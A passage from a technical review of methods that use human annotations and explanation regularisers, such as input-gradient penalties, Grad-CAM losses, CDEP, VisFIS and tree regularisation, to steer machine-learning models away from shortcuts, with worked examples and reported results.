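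Their results for foxes and cats show that explanations are the better purchase when the dataset is small. For $4.80, a developer could buy 100 explained images and reach 79.9% accuracy, while 500 labels for $6.00 would give 75.4%. Labels are the better purchase at a larger scale, where 1,500 labels cost $18 and give 88.1%, while 500 explained images cost $24 and give 87.4%. Explanations are also the better purchase when no more images exist, as with a rare disease.

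### Whether a rationale contains enough evidence

Before paying for thousands of rationales, a developer might want to check that they contain enough information to be useful. The standard measure is the sufficiency score:

sufficiency score = probability of the correct label given the full input − probability of the correct label given the rationale alone

Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "the romance was enchanting", labelled positive, a 0.90 probability of being positive. If an annotator highlighted "enchanting" and the classifier gives that word alone a probability of 0.84, the score is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06, so the rationale is nearly enough by itself. If the annotator had highlighted "romance" instead and the classifier gave it 0.55, the score would be 0.35, which would mean that the prediction depended on the other words.

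The score can also be negative. In a film review cited by Kamp and colleagues, the model gave the words "the greatest family-oriented" a higher probability of being positive than the whole text. The model may also respond erratically to a few isolated words because they are unlike anything in its training data. The score therefore depends on the model as well as on the rationale.

Rationales with scores near zero seem likely to be the most useful in training. Kamp and colleagues tested this on six datasets, divided into 14 versions. Two of the datasets were HateXplain and e-SNLI. The others covered sentiment in film reviews, whether a sentence contains an argument, and whether it contains a certain kind of name or grammatical phrase. They used four language models with 110 to 160 million parameters: BERT and ModernBERT, which read text in both directions, and Pythia and GPT-Neo, which read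 from left to right. They trained each model three times on the labels alone and three times with an extra loss that pushed the attention weights in its last layer towards the rationale. No model saw rationales at test time.

The extra loss raised average F1 in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task. The improvement was consistent across runs in only ten of these: five for BERT, three for Pythia, two for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. F1 was consistently lower in six other combinations. These counts are rough because each combination had only three runs.

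The same rationales could help one model and harm another. In the argument task, when the test topics differed from the training topics, BERT's F1 rose by 14%, from 0.69 to 0.79, nearly matching its score on familiar topics. Pythia's F1 fell by 7% on the same data. No model improved on e-SNLI, even though the dataset has half a million highlighted examples.

The sufficiency score did not predict any of this. Across the six datasets, BERT had a moderate correlation in the expected direction (−0.49), but with so few datasets this could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The other models had weak correlations or none. Kamp and colleagues also trained models to pick out the rationale words in a text, and how well the models did this was also unrelated to the score.

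Kamp and colleagues then looked at individual examples. Predictions were often more accurate where the score was high, meaning the rationale was less sufficient, which was the opposite of what they had expected. On the task where rationales had helped each model most, accuracy was higher in the top-scoring tenth of examples than in the lowest-scoring tenth, by 62 percentage points for BERT, 75 for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. They conclude that the score measures how the rest of the text interacts with the rationale, and they rename it "contextual impact".

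Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. With two classes, a score above 0.5 is possible only if the model gave the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full input, and so predicted correctly, while a score below −0.5 is possible only if its prediction was wrong. The extreme scores therefore partly reflect whether the original model was correct, and are little evidence about the rationale.

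Two features of the study limit how far it applies. Only HateXplain and e-SNLI contain words that people highlighted as reasons for a label. For film reviews, an algorithm derived the rationales from ratings of individual phrases, and the remaining datasets reuse annotations made for other tasks. Kamp and colleagues added the attention loss to the task loss at full strength and mostly used default training settings, so tuning might remove some of the failures. Even so, a developer can't use the sufficiency score to decide which rationales are worth collecting. A safer check is to collect rationales for a small sample and train the intended model with and without them.

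## Turning annotations into a training signal

Developers can use annotations in training in two ways. They can penalise differences between the model's attributions and the annotations. They can also use the annotations to edit the training inputs, for instance by blanking out everything in a photograph except the lesion, and then train on the edited copies with the ordinary task loss.

An attribution penalty acts on a description of the model, so it can only be as good as that description. Editing the inputs avoids this problem by acting on the predictions directly, but it only works if someone can cut the shortcut out of the input, and the edited photographs may not resemble any that the model will be used on.

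### Penalising input gradients

Many attribution penalties build on the "right for the right reasons" loss of Ross and colleagues:

cross-entropy + λ₁ × Σ (A × G)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

The middle sum runs over every feature of every example. G is the gradient of the summed log probabilities of all the classes with respect to that feature. A is 1 if a person has marked the feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. λ₁ has the same role as α in the general objective, and the last term only keeps the parameters θ small.

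In the original paper, a 1 in the mask always means "irrelevant", but later descriptions can lead readers to reverse it. In their survey, Gao and colleagues write this loss with the symbol they use elsewhere for the correct explanation, which suggests that a 1 means "relevant". *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) first describes the mask as marking relevant features, and then as marking the regions where gradients should be small. A developer who starts with an outline of the lesion must invert it, because 1s on the lesion would train the network to ignore the lesion.

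Ross and colleagues considered making gradients larger on relevant features instead of smaller on irrelevant ones. They decided against it because a model that already makes a high-confidence prediction should often have small gradients everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on relevant features should be.

In a two-class model, Ross and colleagues' choice of G means that examples to which the model gives both classes equal probability add nothing to the penalty. If the logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to feature 2 is (1 − 2p)w₂, where p is the predicted probability. In the earlier worked example, w₂ = 1.5 and p = 0.881, so G is −1.14. If other evidence brought p down to 0.5, G would be zero however large w₂ was. Ross and colleagues used log probabilities because they performed best in practice, and summed over the classes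 because this gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone.

Their Decoy MNIST test uses small pictures of handwritten digits, with a four-by-four-pixel grey square added to a random corner of each. In the training pictures the square's shade depended on the digit, from 255 for a 0 down to 30 for a 9, while in the test pictures it was random. A network with two small hidden layers had 96% test accuracy on the original digits, but on the decoy version its accuracy was 99.6% in training and only 55% in testing. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level for the original digits.

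The result was similar for the dataset that mixed flower and tumour measurements. Without annotations, removing the flower columns from the test data reduced average accuracy from 92% to 81%. With annotations marking those columns as irrelevant, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test data included them.

Masks can also reduce the number of labels needed, depending on which rule they push the network towards. On the toy images with two valid rules, marking everything except the corners as irrelevant gave 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, while labels alone needed almost 10,000. Marking only the corners as irrelevant, which favours the top-row rule, lowered accuracy until the dataset was fairly large. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn, since three pixels can all differ in 24 ways but four corners can match in only four.

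These tests suit the method well because the decoys are in a few known places that don't overlap the digit, and a whole column of flower measurements is easy to mark. Training with the loss also takes extra computation for second derivatives, and the loss controls the model's response only very close to each training input.

### Coarser explanations

Single pixels rarely carry much meaning for people or networks, so Schramowski and colleagues apply the same squared penalty to the gradients at a network's last convolutional layer, which represents the image as a coarse grid of more abstract features. Grad-CAM derives its weights from gradients at this layer. Computing the gradient here should take less computation than computing it at the pixels, because it passes back through only the few layers after the grid. Schramowski and colleagues also weight the classes to allow for unequal numbers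 of examples.

They tried it on images of sugar-beet leaves, some infected with Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease. Each sample was a disc cut from a leaf and laid on agar, a nutrient jelly. A network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths for each pixel, had a balanced accuracy (the average over the two classes) of 99%, but its Grad-CAM maps for infected samples highlighted the agar. The researchers confirmed that the agar reflected light differently under healthy and infected leaves. A plant biologist judged the background to be a wrong reason in every case, so they could make every mask by outlining the leaf disc and marking the area outside it.

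Training with the masks lowered balanced accuracy to 95% on test images that still had the telltale agar. To imitate images without agar, Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background with a constant value. On these images, training with the masks raised accuracy from 81% to 87% when the constant was the average background value, and from 50% to 82% when it was the average of the whole image. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of filler. For ordinary colour images, no setting they tried made the network ignore the background completely, perhaps because healthy and diseased tissue look more alike at those wavelengths.

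The coarse grid is also the main weakness. A typical network reduces a 224 by 224 pixel photograph to a seven by seven grid, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, and a small patch may share its cell with the edge of the lesion. Each cell also responds to pixels well beyond its own square, so lowering the gradient in the cells over the patch may leave information about the patch in neighbouring cells.

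GRADIA, introduced in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (2022), rescales the finished Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1 and takes its absolute difference from a hand-drawn mask. The researchers preferred this to the squared difference, which they found more sensitive to careless drawing around the edges of objects.

People draw masks only for images where the model's output needs correcting. In the main study, an annotator looked at a network's maps for 750 photographs of men and women and drew corrections for the 295 where the prediction was wrong or the map was unreasonable, for example because it highlighted a bicycle instead of its rider. Participants judged 81.6% of the network's maps on new photographs reasonable after it was fine-tuned on these corrections, compared with 45.2% for a network fine-tuned without masks. Accuracy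 rose from 82.13% to 82.93%, or six more correct answers out of 750.

The rescaling may explain part of this contrast. Suppose a map has the value 0 on the background, 2 on the rider and 2 on the bicycle. Rescaling changes both 2s to 1, so the bicycle adds 1 to the penalty. If training raises the rider's value to 10, the bicycle adds only 0.2, even though its value before rescaling is still 2.

Contextual decomposition is coarse in a different way, because it scores a chosen group of features together. Rieger and colleagues' method, CDEP, converts the group's contribution to probabilities and penalises the absolute difference from a target, which is zero for a patch. It needs little extra memory, and developers can reduce its resource use further by freezing a network's early layers and fine-tuning only the last few.

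Software made the masks for the ISIC photographs by dividing each image into regions and selecting those whose colour was far from typical skin. CDEP raised F1 on test images without patches from 0.56 to 0.61. Removing all the training photographs with patches raised it to 0.59, so most of the improvement was available without explanations. The input-gradient penalty lowered F1 to 0.46, but memory limits had prevented Rieger and colleagues from trying many settings for it.

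The ability to score groups matters when a shortcut isn't in any one place. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images. An ordinary network got 0.2% of the test images right, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A mask can't mark the colour as irrelevant because it lies on the same pixels as the digit. They therefore penalised the contributions of single pixels, since a single pixel can reveal a digit's colour but not its shape. This raised accuracy to only 31.0%, but the input-gradient penalty left it at 0.2% and a penalty on expected gradients raised it to 10.0%.

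CDEP is hard to apply to some networks. Erion and colleagues point out that every type of layer needs its own rule for separating out the contribution of a group of input features, which may rule out networks built on attention.

It is also unclear how much of CDEP's gain comes from the annotations. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) tested six methods on decoy digits, first with correct masks and then with arbitrary ones. CDEP's accuracy improved by 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 with arbitrary ones, while the input-gradient penalty improved accuracy by 19.9 and 3.3 points respectively. CDEP therefore hardly used the information in the masks in this test.

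### Supervising attention in text

For text, the usual approach is to train a model to put its attention weights on the highlighted words. The weights on a sentence add up to 1, so developers can rescale the highlights to do the same and then compare the two. According to the survey by Gao and colleagues, common distances are cross-entropy, mean squared error and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If only "enchanting" is highlighted in "the romance was enchanting", the cross-entropy loss is −ln of the attention weight on that word. The loss is 1.61 if the weight is 0.2 and 0.36 if it is 0.7.

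Supervising the attention weights adds almost no computation to training, but the weights may be a poor guide to what the prediction depends on. In a language model with many layers, the numbers stored at each word's position already include information from the rest of the sentence by the last layer. If a reviewer's name is a shortcut, earlier layers can copy it to the position of "enchanting", and the last layer can then use the name while giving all its attention to "enchanting".

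Some researchers get around this by making the model select words and then classify the text from those words alone. The discarded words can't affect the classification step, although they can still affect the selection. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) tried supervising attention in a model that answers questions about pictures, but dropped the idea when early experiments suggested it was ineffective.

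### Penalising the outside or matching the whole map

The losses above differ in how much of the attribution map they constrain. Suppose a lesion covers three cells of a grid and a patch covers a fourth. The annotator has outlined the lesion, so the mask is 1, 1, 1 and 0. The model's attributions for the same cells are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3.

A penalty on absolute values outside the lesion is 0.3, all of it from the patch. A penalty for mismatch across the whole map is 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.2, of which 1.9 comes from the model's uneven use of the lesion. The dermatologist probably didn't mean that every part of the lesion is equally informative, yet most of this second penalty pushes the model to use every part equally.

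Unlike the outside penalty, whole-map matching penalises a model that stops responding to anything. It gives a map of zeros a loss of 3, while the outside penalty gives it 0. Matching also discourages swapping one shortcut for another. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised attribution on the patches in skin photographs, the new heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of some images, which nobody had marked. The maps from HINT, a method that rewards attribution on relevant regions, concentrated more on the lesion.

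But rewards may not be enough to remove a strong shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues also tested pictures of clothing with decoy squares. An ordinary network had 58.3% accuracy on these, compared with 89.1% when it was trained and tested without squares. Penalising input gradients on the squares raised accuracy to 89.4%, and penalising Grad-CAM maps raised it to 78.6%, but HINT, which uses rewards, left it at 58.2%. They attribute this to the reward strategy, but something else seems to have contributed too, because HINT gained 21 points on the same pictures when its masks were incomplete and worked almost as well as the penalties on decoy digits.

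Ranking losses are a compromise that requires relevant regions to score higher than irrelevant ones but doesn't fix the exact values. Another compromise is cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two maps and ignores their overall magnitude. Friedrich and colleagues recommend combining feedback about right reasons with feedback about wrong ones, which requires annotators to mark both or to assume that everything outside an outline is irrelevant.

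All these losses improve the map they train on more than other maps of the same model. On decoy digits, the input-gradient penalty cut the share of input-gradient attribution on the square from 23.1% to zero. The share fell from 38.7% to 13.3% under Grad-CAM and from 59.8% to 32.1% under LIME. The training therefore changed more than the input-gradient map, but a developer who looked only at that map would conclude that the square no longer mattered.

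### Editing the training data

Training examples can carry the same information without any attribution. The oldest version removes the evidence. For each highlighted phrase in a film review, Zaidan and colleagues made a contrast example, a copy of the review without that phrase. Their linear classifier had to score the original higher than the copy by a fixed margin:

score(review) − score(review without the phrase) ≥ μ

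In a linear classifier, the left-hand side is the total weight of the missing words. If "enchanting" has a weight of 0.4 and μ is 1, the left-hand side is 0.6 too small, and the training objective penalises the shortfall. This penalty raises the weight of words that people consider important, which is what a learner with few examples needs. It doesn't directly change the weights of words outside the rationale. A reviewer's name could keep its full weight, since it appears in both the review and the copy and cancels out.

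To discourage a model from using a shortcut, the edit has to change the irrelevant part. Schramowski and colleagues do this with counterexamples: a person looks at an explanation and marks the components that shouldn't matter, then software makes copies of the example with those components changed and the label kept. Because the method needs only the edited copies, it works with any model, including those without gradients.

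On decoy clothing pictures, a small network had 48% test accuracy without corrections. Adding one copy of each training picture with a randomised square raised this to 82%, and adding three or five copies raised it to 85%, the same as the input-gradient penalty. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model. If two copies differ only in the shade of the square and both have the label "shoe", any weight on the shade gives them different scores without making the labels easier to predict overall, so the loss is lowest when that weight is near zero.

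Schramowski and colleagues list three options for the replacement values: random values, an alternative value, or the value from another example of the same class. The last would fail on the decoy pictures because every shoe in the training set has a square of the same shade.

Incomplete masks are another difficulty, especially for counterexamples. In experiments by Friedrich and colleagues on decoy clothing, counterexamples improved accuracy by 29.4 points with correct masks but only 3.4 with incomplete ones, because part of each decoy square remained in the copies. The input-gradient penalty still improved accuracy by 24.2 points with incomplete masks. It also needed only a few dozen annotated examples, considerably fewer than counterexamples did.

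Foreground-only training edits the input more drastically, replacing everything outside the rationale with a filler. It keeps the label and adds the cross-entropy on this edited copy to the ordinary task loss, which requires roughly one more pass through the network per example. Ying and colleagues call this training objective "Sufficiency", but it is different from the sufficiency score.

This method needs a fairly complete rationale, since anything the annotator leaves out disappears from the copy. It suits shortcuts that sit beside the evidence. In experiments with artificial shortcuts, Dembinsky and colleagues got their clearest gains from it with patches and backgrounds. It can't remove a colour cast, which covers the foreground too. The network also still trains on the full photographs, so it could learn to judge the lesion when the surroundings are blank and to look for a patch when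 they aren't.

### Stable predictions instead of small gradients

Closing that loophole requires the model to give the same answer whatever the irrelevant features are. Heo and colleagues treat this as a problem of robustness. The human mask defines which features may vary, and training minimises the task loss on the original example plus a weighted task loss on a version whose masked features have changed:

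task loss(x) + α × largest task loss(x + m × δ), for all changes δ up to a chosen size

Here m is 1 on irrelevant features and 0 elsewhere, so the lesion stays as it is.

They argue against gradient penalties because a penalty applied at the training points doesn't constrain the model between them. Suppose the patch adds nothing to the logit when its intensity is below 0.3, adds 2 when its intensity is above 0.7, and has an effect that increases linearly in between. A ReLU network can represent this function exactly. Every training photograph has either no patch (intensity 0) or a full one (intensity 1), and the slope is zero at both intensities. The gradient penalty is therefore zero, yet removing a full patch lowers the logit by 2.

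The penalty can prevent this only if the model is smooth enough that a small slope at the training points implies a small change between them. Heo and colleagues argue that methods based on local explanations therefore need strong smoothing, and that strong smoothing reduces performance. A network too smooth to react sharply to a patch may also miss a subtle irregularity in a lesion's border.

Perturbing the patch makes the model's reliance on it visible in the loss. If the border adds 0.5 to the logit, the full patch brings it to 2.5 and the loss for a benign lesion is 0.079. With the patch's intensity at 0, the logit is 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.474, which pushes the optimiser towards giving the border more weight.

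There are several ways to handle the "largest task loss". The one that takes the least compute is to draw random changes and average the results. A more thorough way is to search for the worst change with a few steps of gradient ascent, each of which needs another pass through the network. Both can miss the worst case, especially when the mask covers thousands of pixels. Interval arithmetic covers all the allowed changes at once by carrying a lower and an upper bound through every layer, but the bounds tend to loosen as the network gets deeper. Heo and colleagues found that robust training did better than earlier methods, and better still when combined with one of them.

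Unlike gradient penalties, perturbations require someone to decide what counts as a reasonable change. This is simple for a grey square but less obvious for the name of a hospital in a medical record. Ross and colleagues gave this as a reason for preferring gradients.

### VisFIS, a combination of both families

Ying and colleagues combined attribution penalties with edited inputs in VisFIS (Visual Feature Importance Supervision). They worked on visual question answering. Annotations give every detected object an importance score, and a threshold divides the objects into important and unimportant. VisFIS adds four weighted terms to the task loss:

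- **Sufficiency** is foreground-only training. The model must give the right answer from the important objects alone.
- **Uncertainty** uses the opposite edit. With only the unimportant objects left, the term penalises the KL divergence between the model's output and equal probabilities for every answer.
- **Invariance** penalises attribution on unimportant objects, using absolute values after scaling each attribution to the same length.
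- **Alignment** rewards cosine similarity between the model's attribution and the human scores.

Two of the terms each need an extra edited input, and the other two need second derivatives. Ying and colleagues compared several explainers with similar computing budgets and were surprised that plain input gradients worked best. They also compared ways to fill in for the missing objects and chose a list of −1s.

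VisFIS was tested on three datasets: CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, and samples of GQA and VQA-HAT. For the out-of-distribution test, questions were grouped by their opening words and the groups were divided unevenly, so that the usual answers differed between training and testing. With UpDn, a standard model, VisFIS raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8% on CLEVR-XAI, from 31.8% to 34.9% on GQA and from 28.8% to 31.2% on VQA-HAT. In-distribution accuracy rose by between 1.2 and 3.0 points. LXMERT, a stronger model tested only on CLEVR-XAI, improved by about one point out of distribution.

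Earlier researchers had found that some methods of this kind worked just as well with random annotations, which meant that the human information wasn't responsible for the gains. VisFIS does need real annotations. With random ones, its out-of-distribution accuracy on CLEVR-XAI was 33.3%, below that of the ordinary model. But training on random subsets of the objects, with no annotations, raised accuracy to 39.1%. Foreground-only training, which keeps the important objects, raised it to 40.9%, so more than half of its benefit came from hiding objects, regardless of which ones were hidden.

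The table gives the results for individual terms on CLEVR-XAI. Stability is how often the answer stays the same when random unimportant objects accompany the important ones. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the model's attributions and the human scores, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Out-of-distribution accuracy (%) | Stability (%) | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 77.9 | 28.8 |
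| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 90.8 | 16.3 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 86.6 | 8.6 |
| Invariance, by attribution penalty | 38.9 | 76.3 | 28.6 |
| Invariance, by edited inputs | 35.9 | 93.1 | 14.3 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 79.5 | 37.2 |
| VisFIS (all four terms) | 43.8 | 91.7 | 22.7 |

The gains overlap. Separately, the four terms in VisFIS add about 12.5 points, but together they add 7.0.

Penalising attribution on unimportant objects was meant to make the model ignore them, but its answers became slightly less stable when those objects changed. Training directly for stable answers, which is close to what Heo and colleagues propose, made the answers much more stable but slightly less accurate on the shifted test. These results come from one model on one dataset, and the shift was in the answers to questions, not in the irrelevant objects. Stability might well matter more if the shift removed a misleading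 object.

Plausibility is also a poor guide to accuracy. VisFIS has the highest accuracy in the table, but its attributions agree less with people's than the ordinary model's do. Across all the UpDn models that Ying and colleagues trained on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error that included zero.

Ying and colleagues therefore looked at about four million individual predictions. They measured the faithfulness of each attribution by keeping or removing the objects it ranked highest and recording how much the model's confidence changed. Among the most faithful attributions, plausibility was closely related to accuracy. The model was right about 90% of the time when its attribution was as plausible as possible and about 12.5% when it was as implausible as possible. Among the least faithful attributions, plausibility was essentially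 unrelated to accuracy.

This fits the view that a model tends to be right when it really uses the evidence people use, and that an attribution shows this only if it is faithful. As Ying and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that making faithful attributions more plausible will make a model more accurate. For instance, easy questions could produce the same pattern if models tend both to answer them correctly and to use the obvious object.

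### Shortcuts that are not part of the input

Every method so far needs a specific part of the input to annotate, but some shortcuts are properties of the whole input, such as the length of an answer in automatic marking of spoken English. Better speakers tend to say more, so length is real evidence of ability, but a candidate can also talk at length without saying anything. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) cites a study in which people tried to trick an essay-marking program. The most successful essay, which repeated the same paragraphs 37 times, got the highest possible mark from the program and the lowest from a human reader.

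They studied a marker that reads transcripts. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the number of words, while the correlation for human examiners' scores was 0.66. They could not penalise the gradient of the score with respect to the word count, because the word count isn't an input. The model receives the words and works out the length internally. They penalised the correlation itself:

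loss = −correlation(score, examiner's score) + λ × correlation(score, word count)

Ranks change in jumps, so the method uses a smooth approximation to make the loss differentiable. The annotation for the whole task consists of one measurable quantity and the level of correlation that examiners show.

At λ of about 0.13, the marker's correlation with word count matched the examiners', and its agreement with their scores remained competitive. Higher values reduced the influence of length further, but agreement also fell more sharply. The penalty was fairly selective, since the marker's correlation with the speech recogniser's confidence, which already matched the examiners', hardly changed until λ was high. A second marker, which uses the audio, behaved similarly when the penalty was applied to speaking time. These correlations are across ordinary answers, so a marker could match the examiners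 on average and still give extra marks for deliberate padding.

Edited inputs can also come from the model's own explanations when there are no annotations. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) search for the regions whose removal pushes a prediction towards a competing class, fill them with blurred or averaged content, and train on the result with the original label. A network that recognises swans only by their heads then has to learn to use necks and wings too. This raised the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used image model, by 5.7% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and by 18.0% on a version consisting of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. It will also weaken a shortcut if the model relies on one. But no person checks which regions are removed, so on a skin photograph the method might just as easily cover the lesion and train the network to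 classify what remains as malignant.

The table sets out what each method needs and where it is most likely to help.

| Method | Annotation needed | Extra cost | Kind of shortcut it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | Mask of irrelevant features, on some examples | Second derivatives, often doubling the computation or more | Small marks and irrelevant columns |
| Grad-CAM penalty | Mask of irrelevant regions | Second derivatives through the last few layers | Large backgrounds |
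| Whole-map matching (GRADIA) | Outline of the relevant region | As above, plus people to review heatmaps | Nearby objects that are larger than a grid cell |
| CDEP | Groups of features with target scores | Little memory, but special rules for each type of layer | Patches and single words, and colour to some extent |
| Attention loss | Highlighted words | Almost none | Misleading words, if attention is faithful |
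| Contrast examples | Highlighted phrases | One more example per phrase | None in particular; it helps most when labels are scarce |
| Randomised irrelevant features | Complete mask of irrelevant features | One to five more copies per example | Marks that software can replace, in any type of model |
| Foreground-only training | Complete outline of the evidence | About one more pass per example | Patches and backgrounds, but not colour casts |
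| Robust training on perturbations | Mask of irrelevant features and a range of changes | One more pass for random changes, several for a worst-case search | Separable features with a known range of values |
| VisFIS | Importance score for every object | Two more inputs per example, plus second derivatives | Irrelevant objects in a scene |
| Correlation penalty | One measurable quantity and a human reference level | Very little | Length and other properties of the whole input |

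## Regularising explanations without annotations

The third term of the objective is useful when nobody has marked the evidence in any example. For instance, it can penalise explanations that are scattered over hundreds of features or that change completely between two nearly identical photographs. The developer only needs to know what good explanations tend to have in common, not which explanation is right for each example.

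*A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) finds that most research using explanations to improve models aims at interpretability rather than better generalisation. Explanation regularisers also differ in which of these goals they serve, and a few serve both.

### Sparsity and smoothness

A sparse explanation is quick to read, and a medical model that needs only a few laboratory tests is cheaper to use. The simplest way to encourage sparsity is to penalise the sum of absolute attributions, as in the worked example, but a model can lower that sum by shrinking all its attributions instead of concentrating them on a few features. An attribution of 1 on a single feature receives a larger penalty than attributions of 0.05 on each of ten features, although the first explanation is sparser.

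Erion and colleagues therefore use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |aᵢ − aⱼ| / (2D × Σᵢ aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the average absolute attribution of feature i over the dataset, and D is the number of features. The regulariser is −2G, so the loss falls as the attributions become more unequal. Suppose a skin-lesion model has attributions of 2 for the border, 1 for the colour, 1 for the texture and 0 for the patch. The absolute differences between all pairs, counted in both directions, add up to 12, so G = 12/(2 × 4 × 4) = 0.375. If the border had all four units of attribution, G would be 0.75. Halving every attribution would not change G in either case.

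They tested this on health records of 13,000 people, predicting who would still be alive ten years later. Each network trained on 100 people, with another 100 for tuning, and they repeated the experiment 200 times with new samples. With this little data, the Gini penalty gave more accurate predictions and sparser models than no penalty or the usual penalties on weights and gradients.

For images, Erion and colleagues ask that neighbouring pixels have similar attributions. The penalty adds up the absolute differences between each pixel and the ones beside and below it:

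Σ |a(i+1, j) − a(i, j)| + |a(i, j+1) − a(i, j)|

The penalty sums the absolute differences between neighbouring attributions, so a row of 0, 3, 0, 3 has a penalty of 9, while 0, 0, 3, 3 has a penalty of 3. Dividing every attribution by ten would also divide the penalty by ten without making the map any smoother. To prevent training from lowering the penalty this way, each map is first divided by its standard deviation.

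Smoothing makes heatmaps easier to read, but it can lower accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it more than doubled a network's accuracy on test images with a lot of random noise, but clean accuracy fell from 93% to 85%. This was the strongest smoothing that kept accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. When the allowed drop was 1%, clean accuracy was 92.5% and the protection against noise was modest.

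Features in other kinds of data can have neighbours too. To predict how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, Erion and colleagues took a published graph of interacting genes and penalised Σ Wᵢⱼ(aᵢ − aⱼ)², where aᵢ is the attribution of gene i and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between genes i and j. The penalty was mainly meant to improve accuracy. Over ten training runs, the network predicted responses in new patients significantly better than one without the penalty (p = 0.002). A random graph with the same number of links gave no significant improvement, so the benefit came from the biology and not from smoothing in general. Nobody annotated explanations for individual patients, but the graph is still a form of expert knowledge.

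### Stability and simple approximations

A stable explanation changes little when the input changes little. If g is the explainer and x′ is a random point near x, the stability penalty is the average of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖². A related penalty, neighbourhood fidelity, is the average of (l(x′) − f(x′))², where l is the best linear approximation to the model f near x. LIME explains predictions with such linear approximations, which are inaccurate where the model curves sharply.

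Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, train models that are easier to approximate. For each training example, their method samples nearby points, computes the model's predictions there, fits a linear function to them and adds the fit's mean squared error to the loss. If the predictions at three evenly spaced points are 0, 1 and 0, the best line is flat at one-third and the penalty is 0.22. If they are 0, 5 and 10, the line fits exactly and the penalty is zero. Unlike a penalty on the size of gradients, this one allows predictions to change steeply with a feature, as long as the change is linear.

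The full version must sample at least as many points as there are features, so Plumb and colleagues also offer a version that takes less compute by varying one randomly chosen feature at a time. On seven regression datasets, the full version cut the error of LIME's approximations around test points by 28% to 97%. Prediction error fell on three datasets and stayed about the same on the other four.

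Plumb and colleagues mainly wanted to make explanations more useful, and they tested this on people. The 54 participants in the final analysis had to raise a model's predicted house price by changing one feature at a time, with an explanation to guide each step. They needed 8.00 steps on average with the regularised model and 11.45 with an ordinary one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose the regularised model's, 11 chose the ordinary model's and 15 had no preference. Participants could anticipate the regularised model better, but the task didn't test whether that model used sensible evidence. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can artificially inflate people's trust.

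Tree regularisation trains a network so that a simple decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, can approximate the whole model. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) fit a tree to the network's predictions and penalise the average number of questions needed to reach an answer. If half the inputs need one question and half need three, the penalty is 2. Fitting a tree isn't differentiable, so a second, smaller network learns to estimate this average from the first network's parameters, and training uses the estimate.

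The tree penalty is meant to produce a model whose predictions a doctor can roughly work out by hand. Wu and colleagues tested it on records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Among networks that a tree could approximate with two to ten questions, those trained with the tree penalty had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than those trained with ordinary penalties on weights. Across all their tasks, which also included HIV treatment and speech, the trees agreed with the networks on 81% to 93% of test cases.

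A specialist in sepsis found the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible, since it used measurements of breathing. The tree for predicting deaths in hospital was odd, because it gave a high risk to some young patients with no organ failure and a low risk to others who had it. Because the tree was readable, the problem was visible and led to hypotheses about missing variables. But this tree also agreed least with its network, at 81%, so some of the oddness may come from the tree and not the network. When one tree fits poorly, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) fits separate trees to regions that people define in advance.

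### Hiding what the model seems to ignore

If input gradients describe a model faithfully, features with small gradients should hardly matter, and replacing them should leave the prediction alone. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, turn this into a training method. At each step, they rank the features by gradient, replace the lowest-ranked ones with random values and run the altered copy x̃ through the network. The loss is

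cross-entropy + λ × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

If the network gives "benign" a probability of 0.9 on the photograph and 0.6 on the copy, the KL divergence is 0.23. The goal is a cleaner and more faithful explanation at the same accuracy.

Ismail and colleagues checked faithfulness on film reviews by removing the words with the highest attributions. Their training method increased the average drop in confidence from 0.200 to 0.240. It reduced the sufficiency score, which they computed from these words instead of a human rationale, from 0.042 to 0.013. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, both measures changed by only 0.001. On artificial time series, the method helped a convolutional network's attributions identify the informative features more precisely with all six explainers, but made a transformer's attributions less precise with five of the six. Training took more than three times as long on CIFAR-10,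 mostly because each pass through the data took 75 seconds instead of 24.

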